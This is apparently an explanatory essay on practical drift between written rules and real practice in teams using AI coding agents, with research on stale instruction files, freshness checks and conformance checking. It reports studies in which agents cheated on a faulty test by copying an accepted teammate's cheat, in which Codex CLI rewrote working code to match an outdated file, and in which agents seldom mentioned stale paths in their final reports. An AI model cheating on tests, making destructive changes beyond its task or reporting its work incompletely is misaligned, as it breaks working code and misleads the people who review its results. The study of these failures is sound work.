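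In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, described a different process, *practical drift*, in which local practice slowly separates from written procedure. He studied a case from April 1994, when two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The written procedure required fighters to sweep the area before any other aircraft entered. Helicopter crews had long flown in earlier, for sensible local reasons, and the fighter pilots didn't expect them to be there. Practical drift does little harm while groups work apart, but it becomes dangerous when one group relies on another to follow the written procedure.

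An agent that has only the written procedure is in much the same position as the fighter pilots. Suppose a team keeps its database scripts in a folder that the standard service layout doesn't include. This works for years, until another team's agent tidies the repository by deleting every folder that isn't in the layout.

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes *work as imagined*, by the people who write procedures, from *work as done*. On this view, a gap between the two is normal, because real conditions rarely match the plan and people keep adjusting. The same adjustments that make ordinary days go well occasionally cause an accident. A rule coded from the handbook alone will therefore block some useful work. Employees sometimes protest without striking by "working to rule", or following every procedure exactly, which slows the business down. A strict gate can unintentionally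 have the same effect.

### How stale instruction files are

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites two figures that suggest instruction files are badly out of date, but the original studies support narrower claims. One figure is that teams never modified 73.8% of the AI configuration files in 441 company repositories, and the other is that 23.0% of 356 public repositories had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed.

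The 73.8% comes from Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*. Only 217 of the 441 repositories had such files, and the researchers reconstructed the histories of 196 over about 14 months. They counted settings and reusable commands as well as instructions. An unmodified file may still be correct, or may be only a few weeks old.

Popular open-source projects edit their files much more often. Zarzycki found more than one commit for 80.0% of AGENTS.md files and 67.7% of CLAUDE.md files. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "init fossilization" for the worrying case, in which an agent generates the file with a setup command and nobody reviews or updates it afterwards.

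Even neglected configuration files may help. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also studied open-source projects whose first AI coding tool was an agent. After these projects adopted agents, code complexity rose by about 27% in those with configuration files and 53% in those without. But disciplined teams may be more likely to write such files, which could explain some of the difference.

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, arrived at the 23.0% by searching instruction files for names of functions, scripts and files that existed when the team first committed the instructions but had since disappeared from the code. They flagged at least one such reference in 82 repositories, and the median among those was one. Only 230 of 18,048 references (1.27%) were flagged as stale. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references and judged 32 to be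 truly stale. The method also misses references added in later edits, so the true share of repositories could be higher or lower.

Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 file and folder paths in instruction files and estimated that 2.2% were wrong. Slightly more than half of these had been wrong from the start. When code moved and made a correct path stale, teams fixed the path in 61% of cases, mostly in the same commit. The paths still stale at the end of the study had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

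A typical instruction file is therefore mostly accurate about names and paths. But these methods can't detect a stale convention. The function `print` still exists after a team stops using it, so a search for missing names wouldn't flag an instruction to use it.

### What a stale instruction does to an agent

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which an outdated instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. They had Claude Code and Codex CLI add a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of 720 choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI seldom mentioned it, and in 20 of 80 runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

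*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) found the same preference in all 39 of its trials, even when the written standard called for worse code. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the scores. Agents chose the better implementation every time when the standard agreed with the code, 33% of the time with no standard, and never when the standard prescribed the worse one. An outdated instruction about a convention can therefore lead to worse code than no instruction.

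Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents receive the two sources. The harness delivers the instruction file as an instruction, whereas the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that hostile text on a web page can't take control of an agent. The same training gives a stale instruction priority over the code it once described.

Their remedy is one sentence in the user's own instruction file that tells the agent to follow the existing code when documentation disagrees with it, and to list the disagreements. With this sentence, 91.4% of choices matched the code, no agent rewrote existing modules, and the tests passed in all 160 runs.

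The result is impressive, but it comes only from projects where the file was out of date. Sometimes the code is out of date instead. In one project that Ghimire and Damian examined, a rule forbade imports of a user-interface library that the team was removing. The code had 132 such imports when somebody wrote the rule and 74 at the end of the study. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence might keep adding imports of the library, because most of the existing code would still use it. The sentence also can't help with the Friday norm, because nothing in the source code contradicts a stale cut-off.

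Mehtiyev and colleagues measured what stale commands and paths cost. They took three outdated instructions from real repositories and had Claude Code fix 22 bugs with each instruction left stale, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs. One instruction gave a test command for a folder that the maintainers had since moved. A typical run went like this:

1. The agent fixes the bug and runs the documented test command.
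2. The folder no longer exists, so the test program runs no tests and reports an error.
3. The agent has piped the output through a command that shows only the last lines. That command succeeds, so the harness records a success.
4. The agent notices that no tests ran, searches for the new folder and tests the fix properly.

Agents used the stale command in 78 of 80 runs. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the stronger of the two models, the first check of the fix ran no tests in 19 of 40 runs. That model needed about 7.8 tool calls with the stale command, 5.8 with the corrected one, and 7.8 again when the command was removed.

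The agents fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions, so a team that looked only at the results would have missed the problem. The effect depended on the task. Agents used an outdated procedure in 55 of 80 runs, but they never used an outdated file location that their tasks didn't require. The harm per run was small, but it recurs because no agent repaired the instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Agents followed a stale path in 133 runs and mentioned it in their final report in only 21 of them.

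### How agents spread a practice

Agents copy the code they find, so they can repeat one engineer's shortcut in many later changes unless someone cleans it up. OpenAI's team assigned that cleanup to its agents.

Agents can also copy a practice that their instructions forbid. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test, and an honest agent could either submit correct code that failed or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

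Rejecting cheats only partly deterred other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats and the record showed the rejections, but 34% of the agents who saw the cheats still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and marked nothing as accepted. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the next round to 30% three rounds later.

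A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before anyone had accepted the cheat. Early warnings cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 of 84, but 82% of agents warned after an acceptance still cheated. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record had been empty). The rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only written notes.

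Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show this effect. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and real projects may rarely contain a test that can't be passed without cheating.

These results differ from those of Xu and Wu, whose agents followed the written rule over the practice around them. The most likely explanation is that Xu and Wu's agents could follow the rule and still finish the task, since the new feature worked with either convention. In Vaid's experiments, obeying the rule meant failing a test, and the teammate's cheat showed both how to pass it and that the system would accept the result. This explanation is only a guess, because the two groups also used different models. If it is right, agents are most likely to copy a violation of a rule that prevents them from finishing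 the task, such as a ban on late releases.

In an ordinary repository, a merge works much like Vaid's "accepted" label. A team that finds a violation in merged code should probably remove it quickly, because an agent may read the code without seeing the comment that criticized it.

### Finding a gap

A *freshness check* looks up the names and paths in an instruction file and reports any that no longer exist. Treude and Baltes's method needs only text searches at two points in a project's history and can run in continuous integration. The check should warn rather than block, since over a third of the references they inspected were false alarms or unclear. A simpler check for missing paths would have caught the old test folder. Ghimire and Damian suggest checking a rule when somebody writes it, because many rules are false from the start. For conventions, a team could use the lists of disagreements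 that Xu and Wu's sentence produces, if somebody reads them.

**Expiry dates** help with gaps that no program can detect. Unlike a waiver, a rule shouldn't end automatically, because its protection would disappear without anyone noticing. Instead, it can have a review date, when its owner must confirm that the reason for it still holds. Teams seldom review rules unprompted. In the histories that Cai and colleagues studied, only 9 of the 504 rule changes whose reason was clear removed obsolete or redundant rules. Reviews can also become a formality, as the six launch waivers did.

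An *override rate* is how often people bypass a rule. Suppose duty managers declared 4 late Friday releases urgent last year and 26 this year. The company may have had more emergencies, or managers may have started calling releases urgent just because they were finished on a Friday. Somebody has to read the 26 reasons to find out. A low rate may mean that engineers follow the rule, or that they have found a way around the gate. The team can check by comparing the release tool's log with the versions that reached production.

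*Conformance checking* compares a whole procedure with what happened. It comes from process mining, a field that uses computer event logs to study how work is done. Anne Rozinat and Wil van der Aalst described a widely used version in 2008, in which a program replays each recorded case on a model of the procedure and calculates a *fitness* score. The score is 1 if the model allows everything that happened.

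Suppose a schema change has four steps in a fixed order: open, test, approve, merge. The program keeps track of progress with tokens. Starting a case produces one token. Each step consumes the token from the step before it and produces one for the next, and closing the case consumes the last. If a step happens without its token, the program supplies one and counts it as missing. Any token still unused at the end counts as left over. The score is:

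fitness = ½ × (1 − missing ÷ consumed) + ½ × (1 − left over ÷ produced)

| What the log shows | Produced | Consumed | Missing | Left over | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, test, approve, merge | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Open, test, merge | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Open, test, merge, approve | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

In the second row, the merge needs a token from an approval that never happened, and the token from the test stays unused. In the third row, the approval came too late, which scores slightly better than no approval, although it may have protected nothing.

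An overall fitness score can be misleadingly high. If eight of ten changes follow the model and two skip the approval, the program counts 48 tokens consumed, 48 produced, 2 missing and 2 left over. The fitness is 1 − 2/48, or about 0.96, even though a fifth of the changes had no approval. A team should therefore also count the cases that break the procedure and check which step they skipped.

Conformance checking can reveal work that bypassed a required approval, as long as some system recorded the work. A low conformance score may mean that people skipped the approval, or only that nobody recorded it.

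### Which side should change

None of these methods can determine whether the rule or the practice is wrong, and teams often change whichever is easier. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which architects had removed fewer than half of the detected violations after four months. The architects often changed their model of the system instead of the code.

Correcting the practice is most justified when the rule guards against something rare and serious. People who break such a rule usually get away with it and come to think it unnecessary. If one late Friday release in 50 causes a weekend outage, a team has a 67% chance of making 20 such releases without one. That chance drops below 5% only after about 150 releases. A quarter without trouble is therefore weak evidence that the Friday rule is no longer needed. NASA made a similar mistake when it took each safe return as evidence that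 the seals were good enough. Correcting the practice also matters more once agents can copy it.

On the other hand, people who break a rule often know something its author didn't. If the repair team now works on Saturdays, the Friday rule delays fixes for no benefit. Engineers also get used to overriding such a rule and may then override rules that matter. With agents, an outdated norm can directly cause damage, as when Codex CLI rewrote working code to match a stale file. The team that moved from `print` to logging should change the file.

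When a rule and practice differ, the best place to start is the reason recorded with the rule. If that reason no longer applies, the owner should change or delete the rule. If it still applies, the practice should change, unless the people doing the work can show another way to prevent the same harm. They shouldn't be the only ones to judge that alternative when others bear the risk.

Some gaps need a mixed solution. If engineers get the database team's agreement only in a chat thread, the norm can stay, but they have to start recording that agreement. For the user-interface library, the check could accept the 74 existing imports and reject new ones, and the team could shorten the list of accepted imports as the migration proceeds. The instruction file should also describe the migration so that an agent doesn't copy the old imports.

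Cai and colleagues offer some evidence that changing a rule can bring it and practice closer together. Across 160 rule changes, the share of files and other project work that complied with the new version rose from 49% in the five commits before the change to 72% afterwards. But compliance was already 76% in the commit that changed the rule, so developers may often have changed the rule and the code together.

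Whichever side changes, the team has to update the handbook, the coded rule, its tests and the instruction file together, or fixing one mismatch will create another. This is easier with fewer copies of each rule. In a sample of 100 popular repositories, dos Santos and colleagues found that 62 instruction files repeated rules that a linter or similar tool already checked. They object mainly that the repetition takes up context, but somebody also has to remember to update each copy. For such rules, the instruction file can instead give the command that runs the linter.
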